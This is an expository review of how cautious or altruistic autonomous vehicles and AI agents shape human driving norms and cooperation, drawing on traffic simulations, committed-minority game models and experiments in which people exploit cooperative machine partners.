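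How much cars with intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) slowed other traffic depended on whether other drivers could pass. With two lanes and 250 or 500 vehicles an hour, the average speed fell almost linearly as the share of ISA cars rose, so they were slowing hardly anyone but themselves. They slowed other cars more at 2,000 vehicles an hour, when passing was harder. On an 80 km rural road, adding a single 5 km overtaking lane weakened the effect. Traffic lights collected faster cars behind ISA cars but also split up lines that had already formed.

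Searson and colleagues recorded speeds and headways but did not count overtaking. They cite Antoniou, Yannis and Golias (2002), whose simulations of driver-assistance systems found fewer lane changes with ISA. Lane changes were frequent around Saljoqi's cautious AVs, which left three-second gaps that other drivers could move into. Both findings can hold because ISA does not make a car leave such gaps, and drivers have less reason to pass when more cars travel at the same speed.

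Liu and Tate simulated traffic on a real road network in Leeds, England, with 120 intersections and up to 18,000 trips an hour. According to Searson's summary, as the share of cars with intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) rose, a smaller proportion of vehicles exceeded the 30 and 40 mph limits, and congestion did not increase. The effect was smaller in the morning peak. On a rural road, it peaked when 60% of cars had ISA.

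Drivers without ISA did not adapt in Searson's simulation. They wanted to go just as fast at the end as at the beginning, so the whole effect was pacing. Searson and colleagues mention an earlier paper that called this influence on other drivers "contagion", a term that suggests imitation.

Stange and colleagues (2022) measured how people respond to such traffic by putting drivers in a simulator among AVs that stayed closer to the speed limit than the simulated human drivers did. According to Reddy's summary, participants' average speed fell significantly as the share of AVs rose from zero to 75%. They also more often followed AVs at gaps of less than a second. They may have slowed because they were stuck behind AVs, because they were copying them, or both, but they did not copy the AVs' long gaps.

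### Altruistic cars at a weaving ramp

A cautious car mostly gives up time to protect itself and the people near it. Some theorists have studied what they call altruistic cars, which pick the lane or route that minimizes total delay for everyone, even if their own passengers arrive later.

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) places such cars at a weaving ramp, where an off-ramp follows an on-ramp so closely that entering and leaving cars must cross paths. A driver passing through in the lane nearest the ramps can stay and put up with the crossing traffic, or move over and add to the traffic in the next lane.

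Let x be the share of these drivers who stay. In the model, staying costs Kₛx + Bₛ and moving over costs Kₘ(1 − x) + Bₘ. The K terms describe how quickly each choice gets worse as more drivers make it, and the B terms cover delay from the rest of the traffic. Selfish drivers keep switching until the two costs are equal, which happens when

x = (Kₘ + Bₘ − Bₛ)/(Kₛ + Kₘ).

In the example, about 60% of drivers stay in their lane, but total delay is lowest when about 70% do. Too many move over because they ignore the delay they cause others.

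In an example with 100 such cars, all driven by humans, 60 stay in the near lane. If 30 of the 100 are instead altruistic AVs that all stay, human drivers have more reason to leave the lane, and they move over until only 30 of them remain. The total is still 60, so nobody's delay changes. This continues until there are 60 AVs and all 40 human drivers have moved over. After that, each extra AV that stays reduces total delay, until 70 cars stay. Additional AVs beyond 70 can maintain the best split between the two lanes but cannot improve on it.

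Wang and colleagues find two thresholds, at penetration rates of about 0.6 and 0.7. They attribute the lack of improvement below the first to selfish drivers, who "take advantage" of the altruistic cars and benefit individually. This individual benefit does not follow from their equations, because if the same number of cars stay as before, each lane is as slow as before and human drivers gain nothing. Drivers also don't need to recognize an autonomous vehicle or expect it to yield, because they respond only to how busy each lane is.

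Between the two thresholds, the AVs crowd into the slower lane while all the human drivers use a faster one, and the AVs' costs rise significantly. Above the second threshold, some AVs can also move to the faster lane, and their average cost starts to fall. When the researchers gave both AVs and humans a mixture of social preferences, the improvement began at a higher AV share, about 0.75.

*Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (Paul, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether individual vehicles would reach these outcomes without central control. In its simulations, 1,000 vehicles gradually shifted toward whichever lane cost less by their own standards, and the same three phases appeared. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone bears the same cost, was about 0.014 when the AVs were fully altruistic and 0.009 when their levels of altruism were mixed.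 Costs were therefore shared less equally with a fully altruistic fleet, but inequality was very small in both cases.

Both models assume that human drivers are selfish. Wang and colleagues fitted the lane costs to 415 runs of a traffic simulator, not to people's choices on a highway. Drivers in these models also can't learn from the AVs' example. If they could, the thresholds would fall. In the 100-car example, the number of AVs needed for any improvement would drop from 60 to 50 if ten human drivers copied the AVs and always stayed.

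### Altruistic cars choosing routes

A much smaller share of altruistic cars can help when the cars choose between whole routes. Suppose a highway into town always takes 20 minutes and a shortcut takes 10 + 10f minutes, where f is the share of cars using it. Selfish drivers all take the shortcut, which then also takes 20 minutes. If a tenth of the cars are altruistic and use the highway, their trip still takes 20 minutes, but everyone else's takes 19. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) shows that in some cases there is no upper limit to how much even slight altruism can improve total travel time.

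Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, worked out when altruistic autonomous cars help traffic, harm it or make no difference. They assume that human drivers always take the route that is quickest for them. If a road takes t(f) minutes when its traffic is f, an altruistic car treats it as taking t(f) + f·t′(f) minutes. The second term is the total delay that one more car causes everyone already on that road.

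Altruistic cars help when every route passes through the same series of points and drivers choose only between parallel roads from one point to the next. The two-road example is the simplest such network. On more complex networks, a few altruistic cars can make traffic worse. In one example with five routes, total travel time rose as the altruistic share grew from zero to about 5%.

This happens because an altruistic car in the model chooses its route as if everyone else would stay where they are. Suppose two cars out of 100 each take a detour that adds three minutes to their trip. The other 98 drivers then change routes to use the freed space, but save only two seconds each. The altruistic cars lose six minutes in total and everyone else gains a little over three, so total travel time goes up. AVs in Wang's model cannot increase total travel time this way, because they account for the human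 response before choosing and could always reproduce the original traffic pattern.

Altruism makes no difference when all routes would take the same time on empty roads. Yi and Wei assume that a traffic flow of f adds kfⁿ minutes to the travel time on a road, where k can vary by road but n is the same for all. Altruistic cars then choose the route with the lowest sum of empty-road time and n + 1 times the traffic delay. If the empty-road times are equal, multiplying every delay by n + 1 does not change which route is best, so altruistic and selfish cars make the same choices. A street grid with many equally long routes across town comes close to this case.

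## When a committed minority changes a population's norm

Most traffic simulations give their human drivers fixed habits, so cautious cars can slow these drivers down but cannot change what they consider normal. Economists and computer scientists have built simpler models in which habits change. These models leave out roads and speeds, and simulate many agents who meet at random, remember a few past encounters and adjust to them.

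### How strangers settle on a norm

In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young modeled a game played repeatedly by randomly chosen members of a large population. Each player looks at a sample of what others did in the past, usually chooses the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. Young applied this model to coordination games, in which players do best by matching each other, as when people choose which side of the road to drive on. If early drivers happen to favor the right, later drivers mostly see right-side driving in their samples and choose it too. A run of mistakes can dislodge a convention, but when mistakes are rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in a single convention over the long run.

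Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, instead had agents learn gradually from their own results as each played the same game with many different partners. They call this social learning, to distinguish it from learning to play against one familiar opponent. It suits traffic, where two drivers seldom meet more than once. According to *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022), Sen and Airiau used two road games. In one, drivers choose a side of the road. In the other, two drivers reach an intersection at the same time from neighboring streets, and one has to yield.

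*Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) extended the model to committed agents, which never learn and keep to one behavior whatever the others do. A conservative AV comes close to this, at least between software updates.

### The same cautious minority in two games

Suppose two drivers meet, and each can act safely or riskily. Each gets A if both act safely, B if both act riskily, and nothing if their choices differ. A driver who meets safe drivers in a share s of encounters can expect sA from acting safely and (1 − s)B from acting riskily. Acting safely is therefore better once s exceeds B/(A + B), which is 25% if A = 3 and B = 1.

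Suppose everyone drives riskily until some committed safe drivers arrive. While the committed drivers account for less than a quarter of encounters, other drivers still do better by driving riskily, so none of them switch. Above a quarter, other drivers do better by driving safely, and each one who switches raises the safe share further, until everyone drives safely. The change would last even if the committed drivers then left, because reversing it would take more than 75% risky drivers.

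In the game of chicken, suppose a driver who goes first gains 1 and a driver who yields loses 1. If both go, each loses 9, which represents an emergency stop or a scraped door rather than a deadly crash. When a share y of other drivers yield, going is worth y − 9(1 − y) on average. Yielding is worth −1, so the two choices are equal when y is 0.8. If fewer drivers yield, yielding becomes the better choice and more of them start to do it, and if more yield, going becomes better. The population settles where drivers yield 80% of the time.

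Suppose committed yielders, whom nobody can identify, now make up a share c of drivers. The overall share of yielding must still equal y, so the other drivers cut their own yielding to (y − c)/(1 − c). The table shows what the other drivers do in each game.

| Committed cautious share | Other drivers acting safely (coordination game) | Other drivers yielding (chicken) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% |
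| 20% | 0% | 75% |
| 30% | 100% | 71% |
| 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 0% |

The same cautious minority makes other drivers more cautious in the coordination game but less cautious in chicken. In chicken, the others push ahead more often, but they are no better off until the committed share passes 80%, because they still meet a yielding driver 80% of the time. If the committed yielders left, the others would go back to yielding 80% of the time. Selfish drivers similarly cancel the benefit of altruistic cars at a weaving ramp by changing lanes.

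Both results assume that drivers can't recognize the committed agents. If they could, they would treat the agents as a separate case, and the agents would make people neither more nor less cautious with each other. Drivers in the Delft simulator seemed to imitate unmarked defensive AVs, whereas the chicken model predicts that people push in more when they can't identify the yielders.

In both games, the share of encounters matters rather than the share of registered vehicles, so a robotaxi that drives all day counts for more than a private car that is parked for most of the day.

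### Which game drivers are playing

Choosing a speed on a busy road is mostly a coordination game, because a driver who goes much faster than the rest has to keep braking and one who goes much slower keeps getting passed. Signaling and lane discipline also work best when everyone follows the same conventions. Leaving a long gap to the car ahead resembles the safe choice in the example above, because when only one driver does it, the main result is that other cars cut in.

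The game of Chicken describes a left turn across oncoming traffic, a street too narrow for two cars to pass, a pedestrian crossing mid-block, or a merge from an on-ramp. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed a merging program for autonomous vehicles that penalizes both sides when both speed up or both hold back (*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*).

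Some situations fit neither game. Rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction saves the same few seconds no matter what other people do. Driving steadily in a jam mostly helps the cars behind, so a driver has little reason to do it even if many others do.

A four-way stop is a game of chicken that custom can turn into a coordination game. If both drivers go by order of arrival, one gains 1 and the other loses 1, which averages zero. Without a rule, each can expect −1. In the model, very few committed turn-takers are enough to start such a custom. When 80% of drivers yield at random, going and waiting are equally good. With a few turn-takers added, slightly more than 80% of other drivers wait when it is your turn, so going is the better choice, and slightly fewer than 80% wait when it isn't, so waiting is better. Real drivers might not notice such a small difference, and both sides have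 to agree on who arrived first. Still, a cautious car helps the custom along if it takes its turn in order, but breaks it about half the time if it always waits.

### Lane changes in Waymo's recordings

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, tried to infer the games from what drivers did. They extracted 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's recordings and looked at two vehicles in each, the one changing lanes and the one behind it in the new lane. They used a clustering program to sort the vehicles in each role into two groups by features such as speed and acceleration, and labeled one group cooperative and the other defective. They then used the conditions just before each lane change to estimate how much each combination of behaviors was worth to each side.

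Waymo's cars fell in the cooperative group more often than human-driven cars, both when changing lanes (69% compared with 58%) and when another vehicle moved in ahead (33% compared with 26%).

In most lane changes, a driver's own interest did not conflict with mutual cooperation. Such conflicts, called social dilemmas, arose in about 4% of cases for the vehicle changing lanes and 11% for the one behind. Counting both roles, the study found 1,117 dilemmas, of which only 58 were games of chicken. Another 593 were stag hunts, in which both sides do best by cooperating but a driver who cooperates alone does worst. A cautious minority can shift a stag hunt toward cooperation, as in the coordination game. The remaining 466 were prisoner's dilemmas, in which a driver gains by defecting whatever the other side does, so a cautious minority cannot change other drivers' behavior by example alone.

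These counts probably understate how common chicken is. The data include only completed lane changes, so they leave out drivers who gave up because nobody would let them in. The labels are also rough. The following vehicles labeled cooperative had slowed by an average of 5 meters per second, and some may have been braking for a red light. Chung and colleagues present the study mainly as a method, because the dataset contains known inaccuracies.

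They also simulated how behavior might evolve by placing 400 vehicles on a grid, where each played the estimated games with its neighbors and tended to copy those that did better. Cooperation rose over time whether AVs made up 20, 50 or 80% of the vehicles. But the simulated human drivers could copy only other human drivers, so AVs could influence them only by changing which behavior worked best. Human cooperation grew less when there were more AVs.

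### Tipping points among people and among language models

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name. Confederates of the researchers then joined and used the same alternative name in every round.

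In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25 to 31%, between 72 and 100% of the other members adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

This threshold matches the 25% in the illustrative coordination game only by coincidence. Both names paid the same in the experiment, so the formula B/(A + B) would give 50%. The real threshold was lower because people have short memories. Centola and colleagues found that participants behaved roughly as if they chose the best reply to their last 12 encounters. If a quarter of partners use the new name, about one person in 70 will by chance have met it in at least seven of those 12 and will switch, which makes further switches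 more likely. If 15% use it, the figure is only about one in 1,500.

The participants had no long-standing attachment to the name of a face, whereas drivers may be attached to their habits. When Centola and colleagues gave the agents in their model a bias toward the established convention, the threshold rose only slightly, but they do not consider 25% universal. The confederates also had no visible marker, such as the sensor on a self-driving car's roof, to show other members who they were.

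*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a similar game played by language models. In each run, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs and chose from ten letters. Each copy could see its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group. For each of the four models tested, groups settled on a shared letter, in most cases by about the fifteenth round.

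The groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. When the only options were two letters, Q and M, individual agents initially chose each about equally often, but groups settled on one more often than the other. Overturning the favored letter took more committed agents than overturning the other. The required share of committed agents ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups built on Llama-3.1 abandoned the less favored letter without any committed agents.

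Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the threshold also varied between pairs of words. With one DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population were enough to replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. For a second pair, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. Even one population is therefore unlikely to have a single tipping point for all its norms, including ones as different as those on speeding and tailgating. As *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out, studies of AI agents alone also don't show whether people in a mixed population would respond the same way.

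### Groups that mix people and machines

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, formed groups of 24 from people and agents built on the language model Qwen2.5-VL. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape in writing. Each partner then saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The researchers measured how closely the whole group agreed at the end.

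The study found no single tipping point. When agents made up an eighth of the group, agreement was 8% higher than in an all-human group, and groups mostly settled on the people's descriptions. When agents made up a third or a half, agreement fell by 23% and 14.5% respectively, because neither side fully adapted to the other. At three quarters, agreement recovered, but people had moved toward the agents' descriptions. Groups talked about a sitting rabbit when people led, but listed triangles and squares when agents led.

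In the test most relevant to committed agents, Chen and colleagues kept the agents' share at one third and instructed them to hold on to their own descriptions more firmly. Agreement fell a further 9.6%, and the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence on the wording, more than doubled. A smaller model that couldn't keep its descriptions consistent had less influence, and people in that group mostly converged among themselves.

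People were generally less willing to adopt a description when they thought it came from an AI. In the group where three quarters of the members were agents, this reluctance disappeared, although people there agreed less with the final description. These comparisons are tentative because the condition with one eighth agents had only one group of 24, including three agents, so some differences between conditions may come from who happened to be in each group.

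Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a game that rewards doing the opposite of others, whereas Chen's rewards matching. Twenty players chose between two identical roads over 40 rounds, and each road got slower as more players used it. A message before each choice named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers might switch to it. Agents built on a GPT model almost always avoided that road, while people in all-human groups split about evenly between the two.

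In mixed groups, people knew that some players were AI agents but not which ones or how many. The agents nearly all chose the same road, so they were close to committed and the formula from the chicken example should apply. Here y = 0.5, because equal use of the roads is the balance point. The table compares the formula's predictions with how often people chose the same road as the agents.

| Agents among 20 players | Predicted | Observed |
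|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% |
| 5 | 33% | 35% |
| 10 | 0% | 17% |
| 15 | 0% | 9% |

The row with no agents shows figures for the road that agents would have chosen. With 10 and 15 agents, people moved closer to the prediction as they gained experience, and by the last ten rounds the observed figures were 13% and 5%. People didn't know how many agents there were, but learning which road was faster was enough for them to adjust. When asked at the end, they guessed on average that 63 to 69% of players were AI, whether the true figure was 25, 50 or 75%.

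The travel times also fit the chicken model, in which people gain only once the committed share exceeds y. With five agents, people and agents both averaged about 61 minutes, but with 15, people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80. This is good evidence that people will displace a predictable minority's behavior without identifying its members. However, the agents were not cautious in any ordinary sense, and people who took the crowded road lost only travel time in the game and some of their bonus, with no risk of a crash.

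In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people who received only anonymous feedback about their whole group also responded to how the group behaved, not to whether a member was labeled as an AI.

### Agents that comply but never object

In all these games, the only penalty for breaking a convention is a bad result in that encounter. People who break a real norm may also be honked at, glared at or lectured.

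*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) modeled how agents learn from such reactions. The agents learned by trial and error to forage in a simulated world that contained a poisonous berry. The poison acted slowly, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They learned to avoid it better when other agents punished them for eating it. Adding a pointless rule against eating a harmless berry improved results further, because it gave agents more practice at enforcement.

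In this model, agents learn from being punished what to avoid before they find out why. An agent that leaves the berry alone but never punishes anyone does not help others learn this way. Similarly, a new driver can learn that cutting in was dangerous when another driver honks angrily, but learns much less from an AV that only brakes and makes room.

Suppose that safe drivers in the illustrative coordination game honk at the risky drivers they meet, and that a honk feels like a loss of 1 to the risky driver. Acting safely is then the better choice once the share of safe drivers exceeds B/(A + B + 1), or 20%. If the committed minority never honks, the threshold remains 25%.

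In chicken, silent agents also take the place of people who would have objected. Suppose disapproval lowers the payoff of a driver who pushes ahead by an average of 1 when all the other drivers are human, and drivers therefore yield 90% of the time instead of 80%. If committed yielders then replace half of the drivers and object as often as people do, the remaining drivers yield 80% of the time. If the committed yielders never object, the expected disapproval falls by half, and the remaining drivers yield only 70% of the time.

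In Bicchieri's terms, silent compliance can change people's empirical expectations but gives them little reason to change their normative ones. Someone who drives among robotaxis every day may learn that many cars keep to 25 mph without learning that anyone disapproves of driving faster. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* similarly distinguishes an effect that persists after an encounter from a stable norm, which also needs shared expectations and reinforcement. Reinforcement on a real street may even discourage caution if drivers stuck behind a robotaxi honk at it for obeying the limit and nobody hears any disapproval of speeding.

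## How people treat cooperative machines, and each other, in experiments

Models of committed minorities mostly assume that people respond to payoffs and do not care whether they are interacting with a person or a machine. Researchers can test this by paying people to play the same game with another person or with a machine that chooses in much the same way. If people treat the two differently, payoffs alone cannot explain the difference.

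Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time and each gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two oncoming cars that meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. They can pass each other if both slow down. A driver who expects the other to slow down may prefer to push on, but if both push on, both have to stop.

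In the trust game, the first player can either end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second. The second can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The second player is like a driver who already knows that the car beside them will give way.

### Expecting cooperation without returning it

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people from an online labor market. Each person played one game once, in most cases for points worth two cents each. Some had an anonymous human partner, and others had an AI partner, which the researchers first described as being developed to reason similarly to humans. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

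The table covers the first four experiments. In this version of chicken, if both players hold back, each gets 70 points. If only one holds back, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither holds back, both get nothing.

| | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
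| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

In every game, people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but they cooperated less with the AI wherever they could profit from a cooperative partner. The gap was largest among second players in the trust game. In both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, it was 13 percentage points, which was significant in the researchers' one-sided tests but would have fallen just outside the usual 5% limit in two-sided tests.

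People seem to have been more willing to exploit the AI when they were sure of its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, where players had to guess what their partner would do, 71% of those who expected a person to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 54% of those who expected the AI to cooperate. Second players in the trust game could gain the same 30 points by defecting, but they knew that their partner had already cooperated. Of these players, 75% cooperated with a person and only 34% with the AI. The comparison is rough, because people who expect cooperation may be more cooperative to begin with. If the effect holds on the road, people will show robotaxis even less courtesy as the cars become easier to predict.

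A wish to beat the machine does not explain these results. In the stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperative partner earns more than that partner but less than they would by cooperating. People still cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with a person.

Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the partner takes a risk for the participant's benefit and has nothing to gain from it. The participant can then split four stars, each worth 50 cents, equally with the partner or keep them all. With a human partner, 43% of participants shared, compared with 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

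People may feel less guilt because they think a machine cannot be hurt, or because they see its cooperation as programmed by engineers rather than as a sacrifice that deserves one in return. Karpus and colleagues also point out that a self-driving car cannot give anyone an angry look, but the anonymous human partners in these games couldn't either, so disapproval could matter only through habits people brought to the games.

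The chicken result is the least secure. In four further experiments, the researchers either told people that the AI earned money for an institution or said nothing about how it reasoned. People still exploited it in the trust game, but more of them cooperated in chicken than in the earlier experiments. The researchers put this down partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general, perhaps because of the pandemic. This uncertainty matters for traffic because chicken is the game that best describes who goes first at a junction.

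### The United States and Japan

For the 2025 study, Karpus and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the earlier study. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| | US, with a person | US, with the AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
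| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Only the Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI than with a person, but the study could have missed a difference in Japan. Across both games, among players in Japan who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with the AI and 69% with a person. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The finding that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is better supported. It was significant in the trust game and in both games together, but not in the prisoner's dilemma alone. The countries were also tested at different times, Japan in the summer of 2021 and the United States apparently before the pandemic.

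On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. In Japan, those who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5, more than Americans felt about exploiting a person. People gave these ratings after choosing and seeing the result. Guilt may have held some people back from exploiting their partner, or people who think of machines as mere tools may both exploit them more and feel less guilty about it.

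At these rates, an AI that cooperated as first player in the trust game would average about 24 points with the Americans and 39 with the Japanese. Ending the game guarantees 30 points. Cooperating earns 70 if the partner returns the favor, so it earns more on average only if more than 43% of partners do. An AI that learned from experience to maximize its own points would therefore stop cooperating in the United States and continue in Japan. In their earlier study, Karpus and colleagues warned that machines learning from how people treat them may become less cooperative.

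The result for Japan may not hold for its neighbors. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat AVs than to mistreat human drivers.

### Partners that talk before they choose

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested machine partners that could talk. In the experiment, 1,152 students in China each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Each partner sent two short messages before choosing. Some students played with each other, and the rest played with agents built on the language model GPT-4.

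The agents came in three kinds, which differed only in a few lines of instructions. The researchers told cooperative agents to care about their partner's payoff as well as their own, and selfish agents to maximize their own payoff and ignore their partner's. They told fair agents to value fairness and their partner's interests while giving somewhat more weight to their own. They never told any agent to cooperate, defect, or keep its promises. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, the fair ones usually did, and the selfish ones mostly defected.

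Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player 10. A player with a cooperative partner therefore earned just 10 points (0.6 yuan) more by defecting than by cooperating, while the partner lost 60.

Half of the students knew whether they were playing with people or machines. Among them, those with fair agents cooperated about as much as those with human partners (the difference of 0.11 standard deviations was not significant). Those with cooperative agents cooperated less, by 0.52 standard deviations, even though these agents nearly always cooperated and the fair ones sometimes did not. Those with selfish agents cooperated less still, by 0.97 standard deviations.

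The other half knew only that their partner might be a person or a machine. For this group, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports a shortfall of 0.19 standard deviations for cooperative agents and 0.46 for selfish ones. Both shortfalls were more than twice as large when students knew they faced a machine. This fits the traffic evidence that people exploit AVs more readily when they can recognize them.

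The fair agents differed from the other agents in what they did after talking, and did not win people over by sounding friendlier. In another early version of the study, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) report that all three kinds of agent stated an intention to cooperate at least 99% of the time, compared with 83% for people. Students found the fair agents' messages clearer, more concrete and more courteous than other people's, and rated the cooperative agents' messages higher still.

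The next table shows how often partners agreed to cooperate and how often they then broke the agreement, for students who did not know what their partner was. The last column is the share of rounds with an agreement multiplied by the share of people who kept it.

| Partner | Reached an agreement | People who broke it | Agents that broke it | People who agreed and cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
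| Person | 69.9% | 54.5% | n/a | 32% |
| Fair agent | 92.2% | 63.0% | 12.6% | 34% |
| Cooperative agent | 86.7% | 66.5% | 0.2% | 29% |
| Selfish agent | 73.9% | 70.9% | 72.4% | 22% |

People broke their word to fair agents more often than to each other. But they also reached agreements with fair agents more often, so about the same share of people ended up agreeing to cooperate and doing so. The pattern was similar when students knew their partner was a machine. They reached agreements in 87.5% of rounds with fair agents and, judging by the reported effect sizes, in about 80% of rounds with each other.

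Game theory experts who read the agents' written reasoning concluded that fair agents broke agreements mainly to avoid an unequal result or the risk of being the only one to cooperate. Selfish agents mostly intended to defect whatever their partner did. Wang and colleagues compare the fair agents' behavior to strong reciprocity, the human habit of cooperating with strangers but stopping if the strangers don't cooperate back.

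They also found that people cooperated most when their partners occasionally broke promises, and less when partners never broke them or often did. The researchers describe this link as a correlation, and it does not show that breaking a few promises earns respect. Nearly all the cooperative agents kept every promise, as did some of the fair ones, while the agents that broke promises only occasionally were mostly fair agents. The finding therefore partly restates the difference between two groups whose instructions and messages also differed. The agents could also see the results of earlier rounds, so some of their broken promises may have been responses to human defection.

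### What people thought others were doing

After the last round, the students earned a bonus if they correctly guessed how often the other participants had cooperated. These guesses measure what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations. Students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, above those of students who had played with people. Among students who had played with cooperative agents, some expected the other participants to return the agents' cooperation and some expected them to exploit it. Students who had played with selfish agents generally expected defection.

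These estimates were the best predictor of whether a student cooperated, as we would expect if students were following a norm. But students made the estimates after ten rounds and may have assumed that others had behaved as they had. They also overestimated the fair agents' effect, since people did not cooperate more with fair agents than with each other. Expectations had less influence on how students treated machines than on how they treated people. Among students who thought that 40 to 60% of others' choices were cooperative, those with human partners cooperated more than those with any kind of agent.

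Liking the agents made little difference to how much students cooperated with them. Students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair than people, but less intelligent. They cooperated more with human partners they saw as trustworthy, and with agents they saw as intelligent and fair. A robotaxi company could therefore make its cars seem pleasant and trustworthy without making anyone more willing to let them go first.

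Some experiments have found that people cooperate with consistently cooperative machines. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) found that about 60 to 80% of people proposed cooperation, committed to it and followed through when their partner kept its commitments across trials, whether that partner was a person or an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a GPT-5.2 chatbot and found high cooperation. In a repeated game, a player who exploits a partner now may be worse off later. By contrast, the students in China never met the same partner twice, as far as they knew, and Karpus's participants played only once.

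### Driving assistance that removes the need to take turns

A machine can also change how two people treat each other. In the remote-driving experiment by Shirado and colleagues, two small robotic cars approached each other on a single-lane road, each steered by a person watching through an onboard camera. A driver who left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of their speed. Each pair played ten rounds, and drivers earned up to $1.50 per round, with less pay the longer they took. Giving way therefore cost money, but a pair could share that cost by taking turns.

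The researchers compared manual driving to two automatic systems. One stopped the car once when an obstacle was close, and the other steered around the obstacle at the last moment. They tested all three conditions with and without two ready-made messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you", using 15 pairs for each combination.

Without messages, exactly one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds under manual driving and in 48.6% with automatic braking, which gave people time to see what the other driver was doing. With automatic steering, the figure fell to 4.7%, because both drivers usually kept going and left the swerving to their cars. The table shows the share of rounds in which pairs were taking turns.

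| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Turn-taking was rare until people could communicate. Automatic steering prevented it either way, and people with automatic steering also sent fewer messages.

The payoffs explain much of this. Suppose a driver earns 10 for a clear run and 6 after swerving. If both drivers keep going manually, they crash and earn nothing, so a driver who expects the other to keep going should swerve. Now suppose the car swerves by itself when needed, and the driver then earns 7. A driver who keeps going earns at least 7 whatever the other does, so there is no reason to give way. Automatic steering has turned the game of chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. Taking turns would still be slightly better for both in this example,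 at an average of 8. But in the experiment, drivers with automatic steering earned more than everyone else, including pairs who took turns manually. Giving up turn-taking was a sensible response to the new incentives and did not require any loss of goodwill.

Incentives explain less of people's behavior when cars had both automatic braking and automatic swerving. Stopping and then swerving took longer than giving way, so pairs could again earn the most by taking turns. When they could send messages, pairs with both systems took turns in 5.3% of rounds, compared with 32% for pairs with only automatic braking. Knowing that the car would prevent a head-on crash seems to have been enough to stop most people from working out an arrangement.

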